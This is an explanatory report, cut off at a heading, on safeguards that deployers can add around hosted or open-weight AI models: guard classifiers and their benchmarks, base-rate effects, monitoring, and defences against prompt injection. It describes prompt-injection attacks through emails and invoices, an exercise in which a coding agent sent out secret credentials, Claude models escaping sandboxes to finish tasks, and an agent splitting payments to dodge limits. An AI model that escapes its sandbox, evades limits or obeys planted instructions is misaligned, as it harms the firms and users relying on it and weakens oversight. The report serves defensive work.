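# Safeguards that deployers can add to AI models without the developer's involvement

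## What a deployer controls and what only the developer can change

Most organisations that use AI models did not train them. A hospital, a ministry or a small firm rents a language model from the company that built it, or downloads one, and connects it to its own documents and software. It had no say in the model's original training, but it can put checks around the model, called safeguards or guardrails, such as software that screens requests and answers, rules on which actions the model may take, a person who approves payments, and a log that somebody reads afterwards. These safeguards matter more when the model works as an agent, taking a series of steps with tools such as email, a command line or a database, because a mistake can then move money or delete a file.

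The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses it in a product or workflow without controlling its training, and the user is whoever gives it tasks, often the deployer's employee or customer. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. Yesiltuna (2026) notes that an earlier text of the Act called this role the "user". The European Union amended Article 3 in July 2026 but did not change the definition of a deployer.

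The legal category of deployer is narrower than the technical one. It excludes a private individual who runs a model at home. The Act classifies a company that builds an assistant on somebody else's model and sells it as a "downstream provider". Neither trained the original model, and both can add the same checks as a legal deployer.

A firm might deploy another company's model as an assistant for its employees, able to read the firm's email, send messages and make payments. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of runtime checks on agents, Ray (2026) gives nearly the same assistant three rules. It must never email personal data to a recipient outside an approved list, it must keep its payments to any one recipient under a daily cap, and it must send nothing more once the user withdraws access. A program can check the cap and the withdrawal exactly, since both depend on recorded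 facts. Whether a message contains personal data is a judgement, and whatever makes that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

### What the deployer can see and change

The firm's options depend first on how it gets the model. Besides the text of its answer, a model produces other information that a check could use. It computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word), which can serve as a rough measure of confidence. Many models also write working notes before they answer, the raw reasoning or chain of thought. Underneath both lie the internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each token. Researchers can train small classifiers, or probes, to read them. In late 2026 access looked roughly like this:

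| Position | Text | Token probabilities | Raw reasoning | Internal activations | What the deployer can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Yes | On some models, with reasoning off | No, at most a summary | No | Instructions, tools, reasoning effort, length limits, all of its own surrounding software |
| Cloud platform, closed model | Yes | Depends on model and platform | No, at most a summary | No | The same, plus the platform's filters within limits |
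| Finished agent product | Yes, plus some event logs | No | No, at most a summary | No | Settings such as folders, connectors and filters |
| Open weights on own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everything around the model, and how it samples its output |

OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold the raw reasoning of their hosted models. OpenAI bills customers for the reasoning tokens but returns at most a summary. To carry reasoning from one call to the next, the customer either leaves it on OpenAI's servers or holds it in encrypted form. Anthropic's guide to its reasoning feature, *Thinking*, lists no setting that returns the raw text. A separate model writes Anthropic's summaries, and the newer Claude models return an empty field unless the customer asks for a summary. A monitor that a deployer builds on these interfaces can therefore read at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

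Token probabilities have also become less available. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that deployers can't get them or use the usual controls over randomness when reasoning is on. Deployers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two models never provide token probabilities.

Developers' rules limit how a deployer can build some checks. Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Fable 5.1 that turn thinking off, write the opening of the answer for the model to continue, or force it to call a particular tool. A firm that wants the model to consult a policy tool before every answer cannot force this through the interface, so it has to run the check in its own software. From GPT-6.2 onwards, if a deployer rewrites an earlier tool result, for example to remove personal data, OpenAI drops the saved reasoning that came after it. It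 is therefore better to clean the text before the model first receives it.

When a deployer uses a model through another company's cloud platform, that company can pass on the developer's restrictions and add its own filters. AWS, for example, passes on a restriction by providing summarised reasoning for Claude 4 models, as its *Extended thinking* documentation describes. At the end of 2025, Microsoft let every customer adjust the severity thresholds of its content filters, but customers needed approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

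The deployer of a finished agent product works mostly with settings. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes those of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Administrators can choose which folders users may open to the agent and which local connectors to enable. They can retrieve event logs afterwards but can't monitor the agent live, because the virtual machine that confines it also shuts out the firm's own security software. In Microsoft's Copilot, a user can turn off the filter on harmful content only if an administrator has enabled that option.

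Most of this is reversed for models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends returning the open-weight model's raw reasoning unless the caller excludes it, a feature the company's hosted models lack. Whoever runs an open-weight model can also read its probabilities and activations. However, the developer doesn't filter or monitor the traffic, so the deployer has to supply every safeguard outside the model. Fine-tuning open weights is training, so it falls outside the scope of this report, which covers safeguards that a deployer adds around a model.

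### Who supplies the safeguard

Safeguards also differ in who makes them, which largely determines who can inspect, adjust or withdraw them. A deployer can write its own. For the email assistant, the daily cap requires a short piece of code between the assistant and the bank, and this code works the same whichever model proposes the payment. LiteLLM, gateway software that routes an organisation's model traffic, can run custom code of this kind. It can also check tool calls, an agent's structured requests to run a tool with given arguments, against allow and deny rules.

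A deployer can also buy safeguards from third parties. The same gateway connects to dozens of their products, from large security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks and specialists such as Lakera. Many of these products screen text for personal data, harmful content or planted instructions, often with a guard model, a separate model that labels a request, an answer or an action as allowed or not.

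Buying and building overlap in Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, where the deployer writes a policy of up to 5,000 characters in plain language and picks a language model to apply it. If that evaluator fails or times out, the gateway blocks the request. A log-only mode records what the check would have done, so a firm can measure errors before it enforces anything. The vendor limits the evaluator to the text of one message at a time, without the system prompt, earlier turns, reasoning or the contents of tool calls. On the email assistant, it would receive the employee's request and the final reply, but not the payment order between them. The evaluator can be any chat model on the gateway, which may include the model it is checking, so using a separate supplier doesn't guarantee a separate model.

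The developer provides other safeguards, which the deployer only configures or responds to. In OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the company's system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has strayed from the user's instructions in consequential matters, such as moving sensitive data. The system can stop a conversation, which nobody can then resume. The deployer receives an error message and, if it has set up a receiving address, an alert. OpenAI also sends such alerts for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex.

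This monitor has the advantage of access to reasoning that the deployer never gets, but the deployer gives up most of its control in exchange. The reason attached to an alert is at most a category and may be blank. OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only where its interface can recognise that one request continues another. Otherwise it sends alerts but does not intervene, and the system does not cover requests made through the older Chat Completions interface. The review also runs while the model is working, so a payment may already have gone through when the alert arrives. OpenAI tells deployers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

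### Where the harm comes from

A safeguard that works well against one cause of harm may do nothing about another. Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside.

Misuse covers carelessness as well as malice. An employee might tell the email assistant to pay a friend's fake invoice, or to clear out a mailbox without knowing what is in it. Misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. The assistant could pay the wrong supplier, or split an invoice in two so that each part falls within a limit on single payments. Ray's cap catches the split because it applies to each recipient's total for the day. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, in order to finish a task. The company thinks that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better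 at finding ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. Outside attack includes ordinary hacking and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can try prompt injection on an assistant that opens every incoming email.

In practice, the categories overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a harmless-looking prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt contained an instruction to send secret credentials out of the company, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attack came from outside the conversation but arrived as a trusted user's own request, so there was no mismatch with the user's wishes for a check to detect.

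Anthropic places its defences in the environment where the agent runs, in the model, and in the outside content the agent can reach. A deployer that runs its own agent controls most of the environment and can screen the content. It controls only some of the defences at the model. It can write instructions and add classifiers, but probes require access to the model's activations, and only the developer can change the model's training.

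### One task, and where a check can sit

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice that a supplier sent this morning and to tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

1. The employee types the request. A check on user input can stop it before the model receives it.
2. The agent proposes a search of the mailbox. A permission limit, which is a rule enforced outside the model on tools, data and arguments, can confine the search to invoices.
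3. The mailbox returns the supplier's message. A check on this tool response can look for planted instructions.
4. The model works out what to do next. On a hosted model the deployer has at most a summary to inspect, while the developer may be reading the full reasoning.
5. The agent proposes a transfer with a recipient and an amount. Code can apply the daily cap and compare the account number with the one on file. An approval gate, a check by a person or a model that must pass before the action runs, can hold the transfer.
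6. The payment software carries out the transfer. The accounts, networks and credentials within its reach set an outer limit on the damage.
7. The agent proposes an email to the supplier. Here the rule about personal data applies.
8. The agent reports back to the employee. A check on output can screen the reply.
9. A monitor, which may be a person or a program, reads the record of the work. It can flag trouble for the next task, or during a longer one before the next step.

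Microsoft offers built-in checks on user input, tool calls, tool responses and output, though the two tool checks are still in preview and work only for agents. This short task involves three tool calls. The firm can repeat a mailbox search or correct a reply to its own employee, but it may not get the money back and cannot unsend the email, so a check that runs after either of those two actions is too late to prevent the harm.

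### Misses and false blocks

A check on the assistant can go wrong by letting through an action that breaks a rule or by stopping one that complies. Ray defines a rate for each:

- miss rate = P(the check allows the action, given that it breaks the rule)
- false-block rate = P(the check stops the action, given that it complies)

Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 emails in a month, and 50 of them would send personal data to someone outside the approved list. The check stops 45 of the 50, so its miss rate is 10% and its recall (one minus the miss rate) is 90%. It also stops 199 of the 9,950 harmless emails, a false-block rate of 2%. About four in five of the 244 blocked emails are harmless because the base rate, the share of all emails that are harmful, is only 0.5%.

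The firm can let fewer violations through if it accepts blocking more harmless actions, or the reverse. In Ray's model, a judge scores each action, and the check blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless emails but lets more violations through. A check that blocks everything misses no violations but makes the assistant useless.

The information a firm can see limits how well it can trade off misses against false blocks. Ray considers the case where blocking an action does not change what the agent proposes next. In that case, each miss rate has a minimum false-block rate that no combination of checks using the same information can beat. Better information, such as the raw reasoning or the contents of a tool call, can lower that minimum but does not always do so.

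## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

In the invoice example, the checks on the employee's request and the assistant's reply would usually be classifiers, programs that sort text into classes such as safe and unsafe. Most recent ones are guard models, usually language models trained further for this task. They check for content such as threats, fraud or encouragement to self-harm. Some also check for planted instructions, which need defences of their own. A guard model needs only the text, so a deployer can use the same one with a hosted or open-weight model.

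Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to write a message that will frighten a former colleague into dropping a complaint. Screening takes five steps:

1. The deployer's software gathers the text for the guard to judge. It may send the latest message alone or include earlier turns.
2. If the guard takes a written policy, the software adds it. Other guards learned their rules in training.
3. The guard returns a label, often with a category such as harassment. A guard built on a language model writes its label as one or more tokens, so the probability it gave to "unsafe" can serve as a score from 0 to 1.
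4. The software compares the score with a threshold that the deployer has set, sometimes a different one for each category.
5. The software allows the request, blocks it, or passes it on to a slower model or a person.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight guard from the company Astroware AI, gives an example of the last step. An application might block a request if the guard is confident that it seeks help with a cyberattack, but send a less certain case about regulated professional advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. By contrast, Meta's Llama Guard 3 normally returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" without a score, so deployers can adjust the threshold only if they read the probabilities behind the label.

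A deployer with its own labelled examples can use them to set the guard's threshold. In the method Ray uses, the deployer sorts the guard's scores for *n* known violations from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (*n* + 1) × *m*, rounded down, where *m* is the miss rate it will tolerate. With 99 violations and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, and nine of the 99 would get through. With a tolerated miss rate of 5% and fewer than 19 violations, the position rounds down to zero and the rule blocks everything. The method also assumes that future violations will resemble the labelled ones.

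### Checking the request, the answer or both

An input check can block a request for a frightening message before the assistant starts to write it, which also saves the cost of running the main model. But it can't assess what the model will produce. An employee might innocently ask for a summary of a complaint file to send to the team, and the summary might include somebody's medical history. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives the example of a harmless prompt that leads a media generator to make an inappropriate image. An output check can catch both problems because it examines the result.

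Some guards can score a request and its answer together in one call. This avoids running the guard twice, but the deployer can no longer save compute by blocking a request before the model answers it.

Output checks also conflict with streaming, the usual practice of showing an answer while the model is still writing it. If a guard judges the complete answer, the deployer has to hold back the text until the check is finished. If the model takes ten seconds to write a reply, an employee who would have started reading almost at once has to wait ten seconds plus the guard's running time. An input check causes less delay because it can run while the main model starts its answer.

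The deployer can shorten the wait by checking the answer in pieces. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard monitors a response token by token. However, the user may already have read the harmless-looking first half of an answer by the time the second half makes it harmful. OpenAI sometimes accepts a similar risk by starting to show the user an answer before its slower safety model reviews it, then intervening if the model finds a problem.

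### Where a guard model gets its rules

Many guards use a fixed list of harm categories. Llama Guard, a language model trained to sort prompts and responses against a list of risks, established this design in 2023. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists 14 categories for Llama Guard 4, ten for Qwen3Guard and 23 for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard. Nemotron's categories range from violence and malware to profanity and unauthorised advice. Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe, which leaves the deployer to decide how to handle borderline cases.

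A fixed list is convenient when it matches the deployer's concerns. It only partly matches the email firm's concerns. Nemotron has a privacy category, but the firm wants to allow personal data to be sent only to approved recipients.

gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, takes the deployer's own policy each time it runs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a conventional classifier, which never sees the policy at all. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier infers the rules from the patterns in their labels. When the policy changes, somebody has to train it again. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer edits the text. A gaming forum could ask it to find posts that discuss cheating, for instance. The model reasons about the case before it gives a verdict, and the deployer can read that reasoning.

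This flexibility reduces accuracy as well as speed. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. A policy read at run time makes most sense when the rules change often or the deployer has few labelled examples.

HaloGuard also starts from written rules, but uses them to generate its training data. It follows Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, for which Anthropic generated artificial examples from a written "constitution" of what to restrict and what to permit. HaloGuard's constitution has 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful one, a language model wrote harmful prompts and matching harmless ones that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the purpose. For example, a request for help with arson and a fire investigator's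 question might both contain the word "accelerant". Because the word appears in both harmful and harmless prompts, the guard can't learn to block every prompt that contains it.

The finished dataset, including small portions held back for evaluation and testing, has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary. The trained guard is small and needs no policy text, but a deployer with different rules would have to generate new data and retrain it.

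*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system. The new system adds a probe that reads the protected model's internal activations. Combining the probe with a small external classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, apparently because the probe picks up signals that the text classifier misses. Deployers can copy the probe only if they use an open-weight model.

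### Why the benchmarks rank guards differently

Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 English samples, 54.7% of them labelled unsafe. Recall ranged from 16% to 84%. The table gives some of the results, including precision, the share of flagged samples that are unsafe. The false-block rates in the last column are calculated from the reported recall and precision. The paper's confusion matrices, which break down each model's right and wrong verdicts, match the 46% rate for Qwen3Guard but not the rates for the other models. They imply rates of 36% to 41% for Nemotron, WildGuard and Granite Guardian, and 21% to 27% for ShieldGemma, Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and MetaHateBERT. For those last four models, the implied rates are two to three times the ones in the table, so the table's low figures may be too favourable.

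| Guard model | Recall | Precision | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" treated as unsafe | 84% | 69% | 46% |
| Nemotron 8B (NVIDIA) | 77% | 75% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 74% | 73% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian 8B (IBM) | 69% | 77% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" treated as safe | 47% | 89% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 45% | 82% | 12% |
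| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 33% | 79% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 25% | 81% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT 110M (hate speech only) | 16% | 65% | 10% |

The paper ranks the models by recall, on the grounds that a miss is worse than a false block, and Qwen3Guard comes first. But a ranking by recall alone partly measures how readily each model flags anything, and Qwen3Guard also blocked 46% of the safe samples, which few products could tolerate. These results depend on counting its "controversial" label as unsafe. If the deployer counts that label as safe, Qwen3Guard drops to tenth place, but it still catches more unsafe samples than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard and blocks no more of the safe ones than any of them.

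F1, a common single score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It depends heavily on the share of samples that are unsafe. With 54.7% of samples unsafe, a rule that flagged everything would score 71%, and only six of the 14 models scored higher.

The results depend just as much on how the samples were labelled. About 85% of them, including all the safe ones, come from a single collection of naturally occurring prompts. An automatic tool had scored each prompt for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues labelled it unsafe if the score was above 0.5. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the unsafe share of the whole benchmark from 91% to 25% and Qwen3Guard's precision from 97% to 34%. The order of the top models by recall barely changes, but their error rates are a poor guide to how often they would be wrong under a different definition of harm.

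Detecting toxic language is also a different task from detecting harmful requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* treats an insult aimed at the assistant as safe, because it doesn't ask for help with anything harmful. The benchmark counts profanity as unsafe. Nemotron, which has a profanity category, caught 85% of the profanity samples, while Llama Guard caught 12% and gpt-oss-safeguard 9%. These differences matter little to a firm that wants to stop fraud but doesn't mind swearing.

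Artificial Analysis tested guards on 7,232 prompts from three other collections. The largest, ToxicChat, has 5,083 real prompts from a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 synthetic and human-written prompts, and XSTest supplied 450 that test for excessive blocking, including 250 safe ones with words that often appear in unsafe requests. The headline score is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores on the three collections.

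On a collection where 7% of prompts are harmful, flagging everything would give an F1 of 13%. Changing the share of harmful prompts can reverse a ranking even if a model's behaviour stays the same. In the benchmark of 14 models, Qwen3Guard scores 76% when "controversial" is treated as unsafe and 61% when it is treated as safe. If its miss and false-block rates stayed the same on a collection with 7% harmful prompts, the scores would be about 21% and 39%, so treating "controversial" as unsafe would become the worse setting.

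The wording of the policy can also change results, so scores for models that apply a written policy reflect the testers' policy as well as the model's skill in applying it. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that allows harmful subjects in news, fiction or education and has no rule against profanity. The policy's examples treat a romance scene between consenting adults as safe. For ShieldGemma, which is advertised as covering four categories, the testers wrote a single guideline that covers more than those four.

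Guard rankings are unstable in other comparisons too. In *HaloGuard 1.0*'s tests, Llama Guard 4 scores 40 F1 points higher than the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but about 22 points lower on ToxicChat. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guards on 13 datasets that include attacks on AI systems as well as harmful content. gpt-oss-safeguard, which came 13th of 14 by recall in the benchmark above, was narrowly the most accurate at 69%, but it missed 49% of the harmful items.

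HaloGuard's own results look much better. Its smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a miss rate of 9.5% and a false-block rate of 4.3% across seven English benchmarks. But its largest leads over rivals were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and its training data drew on the training portions of ToxicChat and WildGuard for examples of style. The training data therefore probably resembled the test prompts in style, although it didn't include them.

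Some apparent misses may also be errors in the benchmarks. The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 of its guard's failures and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". It found wrong labels in only 3% of the apparent false blocks. The team judged the labels by HaloGuard's own constitution, so the review can't distinguish a mislabeled prompt from one that a benchmark labeled harmful under a stricter policy.

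Deployers can best test a guard on a set of their own requests, labelled under their own policy. Public benchmarks can help them decide which guards to try.

### When harmful requests are rare

Most real traffic contains far fewer harmful requests than any of these benchmarks. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

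HaloGuard's small model has a recall of 90.5% and a false-block rate of 4.3%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the model blocks about 90 of them. It also blocks about 43,000 harmless requests, so only about one in 480 of its blocks is correct.

Better recall would hardly improve precision. If a guard caught all 100 harmful requests with the same false-block rate, only 0.23% of its blocks would still be correct. For at least half of its blocks to be correct, the original guard could block no more than about one in 11,000 harmless requests. The next table shows how precision changes with the base rate and the false-block rate, with recall held at 90.5%.

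| Harmful requests | Precision at a 4.3% false-block rate | Precision at a 0.1% false-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% |

A guard's precision depends on the base rate in the data it screens, which buyers can easily miss because "95% precision" sounds like a property of the product. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for a detector applied to three pools of data. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two pools in which most items were true cases, but was 18.3% on the third, where only 10.5% were. The formula above, with each pool's own base rate, predicted 17.7% for the third.

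The error rates in the formula can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does similar calculations for defences against impersonation, notes that deliberately difficult harmless examples may produce more false alarms than ordinary traffic. HaloGuard's 4.3% could therefore overstate false alarms at a firm whose employees mostly ask about invoices and meetings. The firm is also unlikely to know its base rate, so the paper recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible values.

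The effect of false alarms depends on how the deployer handles flagged requests. Refusing 43,000 harmless requests would drive people away from the assistant, whereas sending them to a second model might delay each one by a few seconds. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also suggests checking only at high-stakes points, such as large transfers. A larger share of the items there may be harmful, which improves precision, and a false alarm is easier to justify.

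### Speed and cost

A guard adds time and computation to every request it screens, including the harmless majority. Artificial Analysis therefore measured speed as well as accuracy, sending each guard 450 prompts one at a time. It ran all but one of the guards on its own powerful graphics processors. The results can help a deployer compare guards, but they don't show how long users would wait on a busy server or on weaker hardware.

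The usual way to reduce computation is a cascade, in which a check that needs little computation screens every item and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach back to a 2001 method of detecting objects in images, whose first layer quickly discarded most of the candidates. With HaloGuard's small model as the first layer in the example above, a slower guard would check only about 4.3% of the traffic. The slower guard would not check requests that the first layer let through, so the first layer needs high recall and can raise more false alarms than a check that blocks on its own.

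For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content. An internal model called Safety Reasoner, on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, then reviews that content. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

Anthropic's cascade uses less computation because its first layer is a probe that reads activations the main model computes anyway. The system runs the small external classifier only if the probe's score passes a threshold, and then averages the two scores. In the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this gave better protection than the small classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation. A deployer of a hosted model can still build a cascade, but its first layer has to be a separate text classifier.

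Long texts take more computation to screen. HaloGuard was trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, but an employee may paste in a contract many times that length. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes sliding a window along the text so that each section overlaps with the next, and flagging the whole input if any section looks unsafe. This avoids cutting the text short, which would leave part of it unchecked. With a window of 4,096 tokens that moves 2,048 at a time, an input of 10,000 tokens takes four passes.

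Each pass adds another chance of a false block. If the guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless windows and its errors were independent, it would flag 16% of harmless four-window texts. The real rate would probably be lower because overlapping windows tend to share errors. A deployer should still measure that rate on long documents before letting the guard block them. The HaloGuard team intends the method mainly for checks that run in the background.

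### Outside the tested setting

The email assistant often adds material to a request before the model answers, such as related messages it has looked up. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such additions affect a guard's verdict even when they are harmless. It compared five guards' verdicts on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five Wikipedia passages attached to each request.

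The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on requests, on average. Every request was harmful, so the correct verdict was always "unsafe", and 72% of the changes went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of the requests. When the guards judged answers, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

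A single retrieved passage caused much of the trouble, and adding more made little difference. Even randomly chosen passages changed the guards' verdicts. Prompting the guards to reason for longer or telling them about the added context helped only slightly. A more promising approach is to give the guard the employee's original request without the retrieved text, and to check that text separately.

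*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on public benchmark prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some guard models had seen the public prompts, or similar ones, during training.

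This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The new set had 135 harmful prompts, whereas the public set included many harmless conversations, on which a permissive guard scores well. The new prompts may also have been harder. Whatever the cause, the gap between the two guards is large enough that a firm shouldn't choose one on its public score alone. Deliberate evasion can raise miss rates above all of these figures.

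Language is another source of error. HaloGuard's training data covers 46 languages, and its developers balanced harmful and harmless examples so that the guard wouldn't take an unfamiliar script as a sign of harm. The small model still blocked 68.5% of safe prompts in Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a mostly European group. It missed less than 9% of harmful prompts in each group. A multinational firm that measured only recall would think the guard worked well everywhere, even though many of its employees in India could hardly use the assistant.

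Guards that screen text also do less well on an agent's actions. An instruction to transfer money or forward a file can break the firm's rules without looking harmful. In Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted actions in a curated set of 60 tool calls. On material from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for an agent, it flagged 54% of the attackers' goals and 10% of the legitimate tasks.

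The AgentDojo figure is rough because it is based on only 35 attackers' goals. The goals were also bare instructions, without a record of what the agent had read or done, so the test doesn't show how the guard would handle complete tool calls. Still, the false-block rates were almost the same in both tests, so the guard wasn't simply more lenient. Its categories describe harmful content and only partly match an agent's rules, which is one reason to review actions separately.

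Ideally, a firm would find such failures by labelling a sample of its live traffic, but privacy rules and contracts can forbid reading it. Faulkner and colleagues, all at Microsoft, therefore used labelled public data to train separate models to predict whether a guard's decision was correct, and tested each model on a dataset it hadn't seen. The best model's predictions were 11 to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming that the guard was always right. The improvement was greatest for the weakest guard.

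The probabilities from these models were too unreliable to estimate a guard's overall accuracy, but they were useful for ranking its decisions. With an accepted error rate of 15%, the best rankings let a deployer keep 38% to 52% of the decisions, depending on the guard. The deployer could send the rest to a stronger model if its privacy rules allow software to read the text.

A deployer can also watch for changes in traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested automatic alarms for such changes on four classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The alarms went off after 91.5% of the changes and in 5.6% of comparison streams where nothing had changed. An alarm is a sign that the deployer's earlier test results may no longer apply, but it doesn't show whether the classifier has become less accurate.

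## Defences against instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An email can misdirect an assistant without containing anything that a content classifier would flag as harmful. It might contain a polite request for a copy of some files. Prompt injection succeeds when the assistant treats such text as an instruction, even though it came from a stranger and not from the employee using the assistant.

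The weakness arises because the firm's rules, the employee's request and every email that the assistant opens reach the language model as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the parts different authority, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, compares the problem with attacks in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent those attacks by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation.

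Agents also need to follow some of the instructions they find. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and usefully summarises both. Agents also learn to use tools by reading documentation that outsiders wrote. Whether a new instruction is acceptable depends on its source and how much it changes the task, but an agent often can't establish the source.

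Outside text can also do harm without changing what the agent does. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice with an attacker's bank account number. The agent pays the invoice, as the user asked, but the money goes to the attacker. If the agent stores the invoice on Monday, the loss may not happen until the user asks it to pay on Tuesday.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, measured how often attacks succeed on a real server with test email and chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They tested an agent with five different models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran 169 attacks against each. Depending on the model, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks achieved their goal, such as leaking data or moving money.

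Most research on defences uses AgentDojo, a simulated environment from 2024 with 97 harmless tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. It also has 35 attack goals, and pairing each goal with every task in the same setting gives 949 attacks. Researchers report the share of tasks that the agent completes and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

### Scanning tool results

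A detector checks each tool result before the agent receives it. If the result seems to contain instructions for the agent, the deployer's software can discard it, cut out the suspicious passage or attach a warning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a probe that checks web pages, files and tool outputs, and adds a warning to the model's context when something looks wrong.

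Deployers of a hosted model can't build such a probe, but if they run their own agent software, they can put a text detector between the tools and the model. They can use an open detector or a general-purpose language model with a short prompt.

False alarms can make an agent fail its task by removing information it needs. If a detector wrongly discarded 1% of harmless results, and its errors were independent, an agent that read ten results per task would lose at least one in about 10% of tasks. Zhao and colleagues combined an input filter with a check on each proposed tool call. The combination stopped every attack they tried on GPT-5.3-Codex and interrupted only 1.00% of 899 harmless tool calls. However, they designed the combination for their own benchmark, and the result doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

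Detectors do much worse when attackers adapt to them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues tested PIGuard, a classifier built to recognise planted instructions, on an agent that used GPT-4o mini. PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. A perfect score on fixed attacks may therefore mean only that the detector recognises their wording.

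The risk also depends on how specific the employee's request is. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content said instead of naming an action. "Pay this invoice" is safer than "deal with this email", even if the agent has to find the amount.

A detector that looks for instructions can't catch an invoice with the wrong account number, because the invoice contains no instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures more broadly that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to tell instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but the results on adaptive attacks are a good reason to want a defence that works even when it fails to recognise the attack.

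### Separating planning from reading

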